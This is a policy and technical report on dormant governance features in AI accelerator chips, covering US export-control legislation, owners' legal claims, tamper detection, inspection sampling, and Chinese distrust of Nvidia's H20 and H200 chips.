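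On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to put the three bills in the final package, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The sources described the changes to the bills as minimal. Congress had not yet released the final text or voted on it, so the details above could still change.

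### Foster's plan for licensed chips

Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) notes that the Act would help the government find diverted chips but not disable them. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year. The bill would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and each chip would verify its licence before it could connect.

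Foster had already told Reuters in 2025 that he was planning a bill to stop chips from starting up unless they were properly licensed under export controls. His talk *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (Foster, 2025), from the same month as the Chip Security Act, proposed time-limited licences and international cooperation on licensing GPUs. The Act included tracking but not the licences.

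Foster has not published the new bill, and reports of the interview do not establish whether it would cover chips already sold or chips in the United States. If it applied only to new chips from the day of sale, their licensing feature would already be active when they were sold. If it also applied to older chips, it would be the first proposed US statute to need all three powers.

| Source of power | Require the feature in new chips | Order the maker to activate it in sold chips | Oblige the owner to accept it |
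|---|---|---|---|
| ECRA | Yes, for exports under licence | Only through licence conditions or pressure over future licences | Abroad, if a licence requires it |
| IEEPA | Doubtful, except for foreign-owned property | Plausible for foreign-owned chips | Plausible for foreign owners under US jurisdiction |
| Defense Production Act | For chips that the government orders | Plausible | No |
| All Writs Act | No | Perhaps, in a single case | Perhaps, in a single case |
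| Chip Security Act, June 2026 text | Some features, in exported chips | No | No |
| New statute | Yes | Yes | Yes in the United States, with difficulty abroad |

### What owners could argue

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. A chip owner might argue that ordering activation is a taking, by comparison with *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), in which the Supreme Court held that a law forcing a landlord to accept a small cable box on her building was a taking. The comparison is weak if the chip already contained the circuit when the owner bought it and the seller had disclosed this. It would be stronger if the government made owners install new hardware.

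Courts would more likely treat activation as a regulation of use. Under *Penn Central* (1978), they weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. Attestation costs the owner almost nothing, so an order to activate it should easily pass this test. If authorities refused to renew a licence, a $43,000 chip could become worthless, but even then the government might not have to compensate the owner. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Supreme Court refused compensation to gold-mine owners whom the government had ordered to stop work during the Second World War. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), it held that a 32-month ban on building was not automatically a taking.

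What the buyer was told could decide the case. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a company had given trade secrets to a regulator. It could claim a taking for data it submitted while the law guaranteed confidentiality, but not for data it submitted later, when it knew the regulator might disclose them. Similarly, a buyer who knew that a future law might require activation of the licensing feature would have a weaker claim. The buyer would have a much better claim if the government had promised to keep the feature off for four years and then activated it after two.

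Contract law adds little protection against Congress. The Constitution's ban on laws that impair contracts binds only the states, and a federal statute can override a seller's promise never to slow a chip down. But the government has to honour its own contracts. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), banks that the government had promised favourable accounting treatment could sue after Congress abolished it.

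Owners could also invoke due process, which usually means notice and a chance to be heard. A general rule for every chip of one model does not require a hearing for each owner. But a company whose permission is not renewed because of something it did should have a hearing before its chips stop, or very soon afterwards in an emergency. These rights belong mainly to Americans and to people with property in the United States. The Supreme Court has said that foreigners abroad have no rights under the US Constitution, so the foreign owner of a data centre in Malaysia would have to rely on the statute, its contract or its own government.

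### Chips owned abroad

The US government claims authority under its export law over American technology anywhere in the world, but its officials cannot seize a server in Frankfurt. They can fine a company's American subsidiary or cut off the company's supply. These threats work on a large cloud company but have little effect on an owner with no business in the United States.

Foreign law could also forbid the owner or the maker to comply with an activation order. The European Union's blocking statute of 1996 prohibits European companies from complying with listed foreign laws, which have so far been mainly US sanctions on Cuba and Iran. The European Commission can extend the list, so it could add a law used to order an activation that Europe opposed.

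Even without a listing, a chipmaker would have to be careful. A 2013 EU directive makes it a crime to seriously hinder an information system by sending it data "without right", meaning without the owner's authorisation or permission under national law. An American order might not count as permission in Germany, though a clause in the purchase contract might. Letting a chip's permission to run expire is less likely to be an offence, because nobody sends the chip any data. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which is due to apply in full from December 2027, will also require makers to provide security updates separately from changes in function where technically feasible. That would make it difficult to bundle activation with an urgent patch.

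China has more direct ways to prevent compliance. Its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids organisations and individuals from carrying out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and companies, and lets the victims sue. Its Data Security Law prohibits giving data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement agencies without official approval, which could cover meter readings and signed attestations. Fortune (2025) reported that when Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about its chips, they cited Chinese law and calls in Congress for location tracking, which was not yet required.

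If two governments' laws conflict, a chip's owner has to decide which one to break. Huizenga's text covers a mild version of this problem. It would have Commerce explain how its rules apply in countries with data-localisation or privacy laws, and allow some flexibility there. That might be enough for a location report that could stay in the country. It would not help if one government ordered a chip to stop and another ordered it to keep running, which only an agreement between the two could settle.

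### What a contract can do instead

A seller can put an activation clause in its contract without a statute, and Nvidia uses the same freedom to require foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence. A contract can also record the owner's consent, which protects the seller against claims that it tampered with someone else's computer. Apple did not get clear consent before it released updates that slowed older iPhones with worn batteries. It agreed in 2020 to pay up to $500 million to settle American lawsuits over the slowdowns, and France fined it €25 million for not informing customers.

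A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If a buyer promises to pass the clause on when reselling a chip but doesn't, the seller normally has a claim against the buyer and not the chip's new owner. Patent law doesn't give the seller a claim against the new owner either. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the Supreme Court held that a company's patent rights in its printer cartridges ended when it sold them, whatever restrictions it had attached to the sale. A chipmaker could keep more control by leasing its chips, since it would still own them, but it would then have to finance billions of dollars' worth of hardware.

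A contract also cannot create public authority. If activation depends on a clause in Nvidia's terms of sale, Nvidia decides whether to enforce it and can waive it for an important customer. A government could make the clause a condition of an export licence, which would combine the owner's consent with a public duty. This is probably the best arrangement without a new statute, though it would not cover most chips in the United States.

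### Clauses for an activation statute

The statute has to establish who can trigger activation and on what facts. A treaty's entry into force is easy to verify but useless in a sudden emergency. Congress could therefore allow activation either under a ratified agreement or after the president finds a danger that the statute defines. Emergency activation would end after 30 days unless Congress approved it. Requiring approval is a much stronger check than allowing Congress to object. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the bills considered alongside the Chip Security Act, originally gave Congress 30 days to block certain export licences by joint resolution, according to Kasanmascheff. The president can veto such a resolution, so blocking a licence might take two-thirds of both chambers. Congress cannot avoid the veto by letting one chamber cancel the president's decision alone, because the Supreme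 Court ruled that out in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

The scope clause should specify which classes of chip and which features the regulator may activate, and whether chips in the United States are included. It should forbid orders to create new functions under the name of activation, to avoid repeating the Apple dispute. The maker needs permission to send the command and protection from lawsuits for doing so. Owners must have a clear duty to load the command and face penalties for refusing or tampering. A separate clause should protect hospitals and other critical services.

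Notice has to begin before the sale, when the buyer can still choose another chip. The regulator should also publish the command and write to every known owner perhaps 30 days before activation. In an emergency it could shorten this period, but it should still publish the command and the reasons for it on the day the command takes effect.

Congress should not copy the existing export rules on reviewing agency decisions. ECRA exempts most BIS decisions from the ordinary law on rule-making and judicial review, and Huizenga's text would extend that exemption to chip security mechanisms, although it separately requires public consultation. The exemption may be tolerable for a location report but not for an order that can stop a company's computers. The statute could let owners challenge an activation in a named federal court, which would have to decide within 60 days. An owner with a single wrongly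 blocked chip needs something faster, such as an appeal to an official who can grant temporary permission within hours.

The legal authority should expire on the same date as the command in the chip. Otherwise a chip could still enforce a lapsed order, or the regulator could have a valid order but no working command. Congress should have to approve each renewal, because a president can easily renew an emergency alone. The US emergency over Iran, declared in 1979, was still in force in 2025. The power to activate should end after about six years unless Congress renews it, because by then few of the chips whose buyers received the original notice would still be in use.

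CALEA offers a model for compensating chip owners. Congress authorised $500 million to pay telephone companies for modifying equipment installed before 1995. If the government did not pay, the old equipment counted as compliant until the company replaced or substantially upgraded it. Under an activation statute, the government could similarly pay owners for the time a licensing feature stops their chips, but nothing for attestation or metering, which let the chips keep working. If a $43,000 chip loses its value evenly over five years, 90 days of lost use is worth about $2,100, or $2.1 billion for a million chips. This estimate excludes owners' lost business, which could be much larger, so the statute would have to specify whether to cover it. Owners who had tampered with their chips or refused the activation command should receive nothing.

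## Protecting dormant features from tampering and silent failure

A statute can penalise owners who tamper with their chips, but someone has to detect the tampering first. While a feature is switched off, an altered chip behaves like an intact one. The feature can also break without tampering, and the failure may go unnoticed until a regulator tries to use the feature.

### Why waiting weakens a feature

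An active licence check reveals some of its own faults. If an owner stops asking for renewals but the chips keep working, the authoriser has a reason to investigate. A dormant check provides no such warning, so an owner could disable it in the first month and use the chips normally for years.

O'Gara and colleagues point out that the longer chips stay in service, the more time adversaries have to find weaknesses. Equipment for examining and altering chips is also getting cheaper. A chip sold in 2027 and used for six years would have to withstand the tools of 2033. Its maker could update the firmware but not the circuits. Short product cycles help a little because the maker can fix a flaw in the next generation, but that doesn't protect chips already sold.

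A flaw in one chip may exist in every chip of the same design, which makes a long search for flaws worthwhile. Petrie's main concern is a secret, non-state project with a budget of perhaps $1 billion. Spending all of it to unlock 10,000 chips would cost $100,000 per chip, more than twice the $43,000 price used earlier, but if the same method worked on a million chips, the cost would fall to $1,000 each. O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the design between chips so that a single discovery affects only some of them.

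Similar protections have failed before. In 2021 Nvidia began selling gaming cards with a limiter, later called Lite Hash Rate, that roughly halved their speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limiter from one model, and by May 2022 outside developers had restored full speed on most of the cards through software alone. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks, disclosed in 2025, that let someone with physical access to a server extract secrets from its processor's protected environment. Fixing the underlying weakness requires different encryption hardware inside the processor, not just a firmware update.

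Dormancy gives the defender one small advantage. Attackers who think they have disabled a feature cannot easily confirm it, because a real test requires a validly signed activation command.

### Suppliers, owners and states

Someone in the supply chain, whether at the design company, factory or packaging plant, could weaken the feature or add a hidden way to misuse it before the buyer receives the chip. When the attacker is a state, Ansari considers this a more serious threat than laboratory attacks on finished chips. Altering thousands of chips one at a time is implausibly expensive even for a state, whereas a hidden change to the design affects the whole production run.

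Owners have the chips in their possession and could tamper with them in private for years. Most companies would gain little by attacking a feature that puts no burden on them while it is off, and they could lose their warranty or their next order if caught. Ansari expects commercial owners to look mainly for weaknesses in firmware and licence checks. Well-funded groups in permissive countries could also physically attack some of the hardware.

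A state can own the chips, host the factory, or both, and it can keep inspectors out. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, though the cost per device is hard to estimate. Ansari therefore argues for a standard like the one used in nuclear inspection, under which a state may be able to attack its own chips but not without leaving evidence. This works against a state that wants to appear compliant, but evidence of tampering adds nothing if the state is willing to break the agreement openly, because the other parties will already know.

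Tampering is easier to detect when an attacker must alter many chips. Getting round a limit on large training runs takes thousands of altered chips, which gives inspectors many chances to find one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that stealing a powerful model from a protected system may take only one altered chip.

| Defence | What it can do | What it cannot show | Does part of it have to be active before activation? |
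|---|---|---|---|
| No shared secrets | Stops a key stolen from one chip from unlocking others | Whether any chip is intact | No |
| Many independent blocks | Keeps the check working after some blocks fail | Whether dormant blocks will switch on | Not for redundancy, but a real test requires it |
| Counters that block old firmware | Stop the owner from returning to a flawed version | Whether anyone has altered the circuits | Yes, the counter and firmware check |
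| Tamper-evident enclosure | Shows an inspector that someone opened it | Changes made before the factory sealed it | No |
| Tamper-responsive enclosure | Wipes keys or disables the chip when someone opens it | Changes made before the factory sealed it | Yes, the sensors |
| Periodic attestation and self-tests | Report the firmware, the settings and the test results | Faults in circuits that the tests miss | Yes |
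| Teardown | Shows whether a sampled chip matches its design | The condition of any particular chip outside the sample | No |

### Protection inside the chip

If every chip contained the same secret key, an attacker could extract it from one chip and use it against all the others. Petrie's main design avoids this by storing only the authoriser's public key, which can't be used to make licences. His alternative designs that need secrets would give each chip its own.

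Attestation depends on the chip's signing key staying secret. O'Gara and colleagues recommend that each chip generate its own key, so that no copy exists outside the chip. Even if a thief extracts the key, they can impersonate only that chip, and the authorities may notice if the same identity is used in two places.

Independent security blocks protect against accidents as well as attacks. Suppose each of 1,000 blocks has a 2 per cent chance per year of failing in a way that lets unlicensed work through. After five years almost 100 would have failed, but the remaining 900 or so would still stop an unlicensed chip. A single check with the same failure rate would have almost a 10 per cent chance of having failed by then. The advantage disappears if the blocks all depend on the same part at activation, such as the circuit that burns their fuses.

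Ansari doubts that the blocks can be as small as Petrie proposes. He thinks Petrie's budget of 40,000 transistors looks tight once the designer adds circuits that detect power supply disturbances and hide clues about the calculation. Petrie also recommends auditing the chip's layout to confirm that work cannot bypass the blocks. An auditor can do this before production, while the feature is still inactive.

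Counters that block old firmware matter more for a dormant feature than for an active one. If the maker fixed a flaw in the licence check two years after sale, the owner of a chip without such a counter could install the fix, pass an inspection, and return to the flawed version before activation. The counter has to keep its value through power cuts, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest a capacitor that holds enough energy to save it. But a counter cannot help if the owner never installs the fix, and it does not detect physical damage to the feature.

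### Seals and enclosures

An enclosure has to protect the chip from the day of sale. If the authorities add seals only at activation, any tampering the owner has already done will remain in place.

A tamper-evident enclosure lets an inspector quickly see whether someone has opened it, though it doesn't prevent them from doing so. Petrie and Aarne suggest borrowing seals and round-the-clock cameras from nuclear monitoring, and note that many data centres already have cameras. Researchers have defeated some older seals, but Petrie and Aarne think it would be hard to open a large share of a data centre's accelerators without leaving a trace. This approach suits dormant features well because it needs no power and cannot stop a chip by mistake, but it does nothing until an inspector arrives.

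A tamper-responsive enclosure reacts to tampering automatically. For example, sensors can measure the electrical properties of a fine mesh in the walls, and if the mesh breaks, the chip erases its keys or permanently disables itself. Such enclosures exist for small security processors. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four devices from IBM and Private Machines had the highest rating under the US government's FIPS 140 standard. An AI accelerator is much harder to enclose because it can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through the same walls that keep attackers out.

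Tamper sensors usually need a battery because an attacker could otherwise unplug the chip before opening its enclosure. A physically unclonable function can avoid the need for a battery by deriving a key from tiny variations in the enclosure's material. Opening the enclosure changes these variations, so the chip can no longer reconstruct the key. But deriving the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks unless the chip also has active sensors.

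Large enclosures are easier to build than small ones but harder to keep shut. If each accelerator had a 2 per cent chance of needing repair in a year, the chance that at least one in a sealed rack of 72 needed it would be

*1 − 0.98<sup>72</sup> ≈ 77 per cent*.

Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators, so that the rack can keep working after a few failures without anyone opening it.

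False alarms are a serious problem while governance features are dormant. If one enclosure in a thousand wrongly disabled its chip each year, a cluster of 32,000 would lose a chip about every 11 days, or $1.4 million of hardware a year. The buyer would bear this cost even though the governance feature was switched off. A better response during dormancy would be to erase only the attestation key. The chip would keep working but could no longer prove its identity, and the authorities would treat it as suspect until someone had inspected it. Petrie and colleagues treat disabling the chip as an optional addition to erasing its secrets. They also want the tamper response to be separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

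Logs can fill some of the gaps between inspections. *International Security Applications* suggests that each chip record when it was switched on and off, and that the owner explain long periods without power. An unexplained week without power would help inspectors decide where to look, though it would not prove tampering. The chip would need a working clock and protected memory from the start, and the buyer would have to accept that part of the governance hardware was never off.

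### Asking the chip whether its feature still works

Periodic attestation is the cheapest check because nobody has to visit the chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator send a frequent "all OK" signal and that someone investigate any that stop sending it. For a dormant feature, the attestation could be a signed statement covering the firmware version, the fuse settings and the authoriser's key.

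Checking a chip's settings shows little about whether its circuits work. An unburnt fuse reads the same whether or not the chip can still burn it. One way to test this would be to include spare fuses and have the chip burn one each year, which would use six over a six-year life. A successful burn would show that the voltage supply and the writing circuit worked that day, but the fuse that controls the feature could still be faulty.

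A chip can test its licence check without interrupting users. The root of trust gives the check one valid test licence and one with a damaged signature, and the check should accept the first and reject the second. The chip signs the result like any other attestation. This tests the part of the circuit that makes the decision but not the part that blocks work. Testing that part requires the chip to stop some work, at least briefly.

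Self-tests also create new risks. The test licence must not work as a real one, and nobody should be able to leave the chip in test mode. An attacker who has stolen the chip's signing key can report a passing result from a chip whose feature no longer exists. Physical inspection is still necessary because it does not rely on the chip's own report.

### How many chips to inspect

Suppose someone has altered a share *p* of the chips, and an inspector examines *n* chosen at random. The probability that the sample includes at least one altered chip is

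*1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>*.

If 1 per cent are altered, each chip in the sample has a 99 per cent chance of being intact. The inspector needs 0.99<sup>*n*</sup> to be no more than 0.05, so

*n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1*.

If 1 per cent of the chips have been altered, examining 299 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. For other small shares, dividing three by the share of altered chips gives approximately the number to examine for the same chance.

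| Share of chips altered | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 3.2% | 93 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The size of the fleet hardly matters if it is much larger than the sample. In a fleet of a million, 32,000 altered chips, enough for the illustrative training run used earlier, would make up 3.2 per cent, so the inspector would need to examine only 93 chips. But if the fleet contained a single altered chip, a sample of 299 would have only a 0.03 per cent chance of including it.

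An inspector who examines 299 chips and finds none altered can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the fleet is altered. In a fleet of a million, that could still mean almost 10,000 altered chips. This assumes that the inspector recognises every altered chip examined. If the chance of recognising one is only 50 per cent, the inspector would need to examine 598 chips for the same confidence.

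The rule fails completely if the owner chooses which chips to show. An owner who has altered 200 of 20,000 chips can present 299 of the 19,800 intact ones, and even a perfect inspection will find no tampering. The inspector would have to inspect 19,801 chips to be certain of including an altered one.

An owner could also influence the choice in less obvious ways, such as by claiming that the 200 altered chips are away for repair. The inspector should count a selected chip as suspect until the owner produces it. If an honest owner had 1 per cent of the fleet under repair, about three chips in a sample of 299 would be missing, few enough to follow up individually.

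The inspector should also draw the sample from the register of chips sold, because a sample drawn from the racks on display would miss any chips kept in a hidden room. The owner should learn which chips were selected only when the inspection begins. Each selected chip should then sign a fresh random number, so that the owner cannot present one intact chip under several identities.

### Taking chips apart

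Inspectors can check a chip's seal and leave the chip usable, but they have to destroy the chip to compare its circuits with the original design. Petrie recommends making this comparison on a statistical sample of manufactured chips and auditing the final design. The audit is essential because a teardown can only show that a chip matches its design, even if the design is flawed. O'Gara and colleagues warn that smaller circuits and more complicated packaging make hidden changes harder to find.

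*International Security Applications* proposes extensively testing about one in 1,000 finished devices. Testers would check how each device behaves and whether its tamper response works, then image the circuits of at least some of them. If 1,000 devices were compromised, the chance of sampling at least one would be 63 per cent. (The paper's footnote gives the right figure but mislabels the formula as the chance of sampling none.) With 10,000 compromised devices, the number at which Petrie begins to worry, the chance would be over 99.99 per cent.

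Testing a fixed fraction of chips works poorly for small batches. One in 1,000 from a batch of 10,000 is only ten chips, and if 1 per cent of the batch were altered, the testers would have less than a 10 per cent chance of sampling an altered chip. In a production run of five million, the same fraction is 5,000 chips, worth $215 million. A sample of 299 would cost about $13 million and have a 95 per cent chance of finding alterations to 1 per cent of the run. If only 1,000 of the five million chips were altered, however, that sample would probably miss them all, so the right sample size depends on how many altered chips would be dangerous.

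Testers should be independent of the manufacturer. *International Security Applications* proposes sending chips from each production line to randomly chosen testing facilities, so that an attacker could not steer a compromised batch to a compromised laboratory. It also considers having rival blocs each supply a guarantee processor, with the two processors checking each other. A state could then trust the result without trusting the other bloc, though the extra parts might raise the cost of the security hardware from, say, 5 per cent of the chip's cost to 10 per cent.

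### When the feature breaks by itself

Even if nobody tampers with a dormant feature, its battery may run down, its memory may lose data, or its fuse-writing circuit may fail. The chip would keep doing the owner's work at full speed, so the owner would have no reason to report a fault.

Engineers use a simple rule for emergency equipment that sits idle between tests. Let λ be the probability that the feature fails in a year, and *T* the number of years between tests. If a failure is equally likely at any time between two tests, the feature stays broken for an average of *T*/2 years before anyone finds out. The share of time for which it is unavailable is therefore about

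*λT ÷ 2*.

No failure rate for a dormant licensing feature is publicly known, so this example assumes an annual rate (λ) of 2 per cent. If nobody tests the feature for five years, it is unavailable for an average of about 5 per cent of that time (0.02 × 5 ÷ 2). With yearly tests, this falls to 1 per cent.

The averages understate the danger of activating the features late. After five years without a test, almost 10 per cent of the features would have failed. In a fleet of a million chips, those without a working feature would be enough for almost three 32,000-chip training runs. With yearly tests and prompt repairs, no more than 2 per cent of the features would be broken at any time.

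The rule assumes that each test finds every fault. If yearly self-tests covered only four-fifths of the possible failures, the covered failures would make the feature unavailable 0.8 per cent of the time. The other fifth would go unchecked for five years and add another 1 per cent. A designer would reduce downtime more by adding tests for the unchecked circuits than by testing the others twice as often.

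The rule also assumes that features fail independently. A flaw in the clock or an expired certificate could disable every chip of one model on the same day, and batteries of the same age may run down together. Yearly tests might reveal such a problem, but the average would not predict it.

Buyers complain if a dormant feature wrongly slows a chip, but nobody complains if it loses the ability to activate. A manufacturer that relied on complaints would therefore keep adjusting the feature to be less likely to interfere, and might eventually make it unable to activate at all.

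### Trial activation

Only a trial activation tests the whole process together, from signing and delivering the command to the chip's response and its return to normal. In a trial of a licensing feature, the chip could run under a one-hour test licence, stop when it expired, and restart after receiving another. A metering trial could run a known workload and compare the chip's count with the expected total.

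Trials on a random sample can measure the failure rate and show whether the self-tests are reliable, but they do not find or repair faults in chips outside the sample. Putting 299 chips through a trial each year would leave the other million untested. A sensible programme would therefore run self-tests on every chip at least once a year and full trials on a few hundred.

The interruption need not be expensive, since an hour of a chip's time is worth about $1 at the depreciation rate assumed earlier for compensation. But stopping one chip can interrupt a training job on thousands of others, so the owner should be able to schedule the trial during planned maintenance. The inspector would still choose the chips, and the owner would have to make them available within a short period, to limit the time for repairs or substitutions.

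Trial commands need stricter limits than real ones because people will sign them more often. Each command could name particular chips and expire after an hour, and each chip could be limited to two trials a year. Anyone who stole the trial key could then cause inconvenience but not a long shutdown. Trials must use the same circuits as a real activation, since testing a separate path would not show whether real activation works.

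Burning a fuse is permanent, so a feature that depends on it cannot be fully tested on a chip where it must stay dormant. Chips that owners are about to retire are a useful substitute because they have spent years in real data centres and almost nothing is lost by activating their features. The authorities would again have to select the chips at random, since an owner could otherwise send in only chips it had not tampered with.

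Trials also deprive the defender of the small advantage described earlier. Once a chip has received a genuine trial command, its owner can see whether an alteration defeats it. When the chip owners are mainly cooperative companies, the knowledge gained from trials is probably worth more than the secrecy lost. Against a hostile state, the defender would do better to run trials on chips that inspectors have taken away.

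### What to do with chips that fail

A failed test is not proof of tampering, so the operator should first reinstall the firmware and repeat the test. If the chip fails again, an inspector can check the seal and compare the chip's record with those of other chips from the same batch.

The pattern of failures is often more informative than any single failure. At a failure rate of 2 per cent, an owner with 10,000 chips would expect about 200 failures, and chance alone would rarely produce more than about 230. If 300 failed, the inspector should find out whether they came from a bad batch. If chips are mixed randomly among customers, as described earlier to guard against sabotaged batches, a manufacturing fault should affect many owners, so excess failures for only one owner would be a sign of tampering.

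If 2 per cent of chips failed each year, a fleet of a million would have about 20,000 failures a year, and replacing them all would cost $860 million. It would be cheaper to leave most of these chips in use at known sites, inspect them more often, and limit how many one owner could hold. The authorities should replace them when they leave those sites or when the total number of failed chips becomes large enough to matter.

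A list of chips whose governance features have failed would need to be kept confidential, because smugglers could use it to find them. A chip that runs perfectly but cannot enforce a licence is worth more to a smuggler than an intact one. When owners retire these chips, they should send them to a trusted facility for destruction, as *International Security Applications* recommends for failed devices.

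Owners also need a reason to report faults honestly. They will avoid testing if they have to pay for replacements, but if every failed chip is replaced with a new one, some will break the feature on old chips to get an upgrade. Paying owners the failed chip's current second-hand value would reduce both temptations. An owner who had opened the enclosure would receive nothing, although one who opened it accidentally during maintenance should be able to appeal quickly.

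## Why buyers distrust dormant features

The tests and seals that keep a dormant feature working also make it more worrying to buyers. A regulator wants a licence check that nobody can remove, but such a check also gives a foreign authority a way to stop the computers of a cloud company in Germany or India.

### The buyer's argument

A buyer's case against a dormant feature has four premises:

1. The feature can harm me.
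2. Someone else decides when it takes effect.
3. I cannot verify that it is off, or that it does only what the seller says.
4. If someone misuses it, I may have no recourse.

A buyer who accepts all four should demand a lower price or choose a different chip.

Buyers have reason to distrust a dormant licensing feature. Once it is switched on, a chip without a licence can stop working, and the authoriser decides whether to issue one. Attestation might show that the fuse controlling the feature is intact, but the buyer would have to trust a signature from the manufacturer's own hardware and could not rule out another circuit that does the same job. It is even harder to verify what the feature will be used for. One government might introduce it to enforce a treaty on dangerous training runs, and the next might use it in a trade dispute. A foreign owner who objected would have few rights in an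 American court and, during a shortage, might be unable to buy replacement chips.

Attestation alone gives the buyer much less to fear. It cannot slow the chip down, and the signed statements travel over the owner's network, so the owner can inspect and block them. The remaining risks are indirect, such as a location report helping an enemy find a sensitive data centre or giving a supplier a reason to refuse the next order. Metering is somewhat worse, because the totals reveal how much computing a company does and could later be used to set a limit.

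Some buyers also see attestation as a first step towards an off-switch, and they can point to published proposals. In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, Kellerman quotes a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggesting that a chip could check its own location and automatically deactivate if it is in an unauthorised area. Kellerman argues that the ability to track and disable the world's AI chips would transfer enormous power to the United States. He adds that the US government could easily subpoena location data even if only the exporters held it.

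Distrust can cost a seller money even if no customer leaves. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that a $43,000 chip will be permanently stopped halfway through its life, when it is worth $21,500. The expected loss is $430, which is 1 per cent of the price and more than eight times the $50 allowed for the hardware in the earlier example. If the seller lowers its price by that amount, it loses as much revenue as if 1 per cent of its customers had left, but it still has to make all the chips. A large operator would probably want a bigger discount, because an authority that stopped one of its chips might stop them all. An operator with 20,000 chips would then lose $430 million in a single day.

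### What buyers already accept

Supporters of dormant features can reply that buyers already accept the risk of a vendor disabling their chips. Nvidia signs the firmware for its GPUs, so it could release an update that stopped the GPUs from working, and customers still install its updates.

With most dormant features, an owner can decline an update and keep running the chip as bought, which partly answers buyers' distrust. The owner can't do this if the feature relies on an expiring permission.

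Buyers and vendors usually want the same thing. A chipmaker that disabled its customers' hardware would lose their business, so customers have a reason to trust its updates. But a government with no such incentive might be the one to authorise switching on a dormant feature. It could also compel the chipmaker to use the feature more easily once it was built, as the Apple dispute suggests.

The reply still shows that removing the dormant feature would not end the buyer's dependence. Kellerman compares AI chips with the F-35, an American fighter jet that many allies fly. Rumours that it has a secret kill switch were false, but it needs American maintenance, software updates and intelligence data, all of which Washington could withhold. An AI chip depends less on its maker and can run for years without help. Still, a buyer who fears the US government has some reason to worry about the chips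 already on sale, and in 2025 a Chinese regulator acted on that worry.

### China questions Nvidia about the H20

Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, to comply with US export controls. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 and relented in July. About two weeks later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor" risks and submit supporting material (CTV News, *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*).

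To explain its suspicion, the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. It also claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely (TRT World, 2025). The notice did not identify a specific flaw, and the researchers who favoured on-chip controls were mostly describing what chipmakers could build. The regulator could therefore question a product on sale because of proposals alone.

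China's summons of Nvidia over backdoor risks in its H20 chip had limited legal weight, because Chinese law does not typically treat a summons as an administrative penalty (Geopolitechs, *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, 2025). The summons could still affect sales. Chinese experts quoted in CTILS's *Experts* (2025) predicted that Nvidia's business would suffer worldwide if anyone confirmed the risks.

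The same day, Nvidia denied that its chips gave anyone a remote way to access or control them. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer reply in English and Chinese. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* describes it as a response to both the Chinese questions and the American proposals.

Reber mainly argues that good security comes from several layers of protection, whereas a kill switch creates one point whose failure can disable everything. He notes that Nvidia's GPUs are used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar, and compares a hardwired switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. He accepts smartphone features such as remote wiping because they are optional and the user controls them.

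The point about single failures is strong against any scheme in which one stolen key could stop millions of chips, but weaker against one that splits the key among several holders. Nvidia's argument that no secret backdoor can be good does not apply to a feature that the seller discloses before the sale. The comparison to a car dealer who keeps a remote control for the parking brake is the better objection, because a driver would dislike that even if the dealer had disclosed it. Reber's distinction between optional software and imposed hardware has become harder for Nvidia to maintain now that the company requires foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence, although that service still cannot stop a chip.

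### What China went on to buy

Sales of the H20 did not recover. In August 2025 Chinese authorities discouraged companies from using it, especially for government work. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to October, and blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China. Nvidia had also said that its mid-2025 revenue forecast would have been about $8 billion higher without the halt in H20 sales. That figure sometimes appears in this debate, but the American ban caused the shortfall, so it is not evidence of distrust.

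The H200 is much more powerful, and its case is better documented. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy it. The American rules included testing by an independent laboratory in the United States, which would do little to reassure a buyer worried about American tampering. On 24 February 2026, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

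By July, the main obstacle was the Chinese government. *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) reported that China might let its companies buy 200,000 H200s, less than half of what they had requested. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found that the US was licensing more buyers but deliveries remained negligible. The first approved deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that China licensed the imports case by case and that most of each company's American-approved allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

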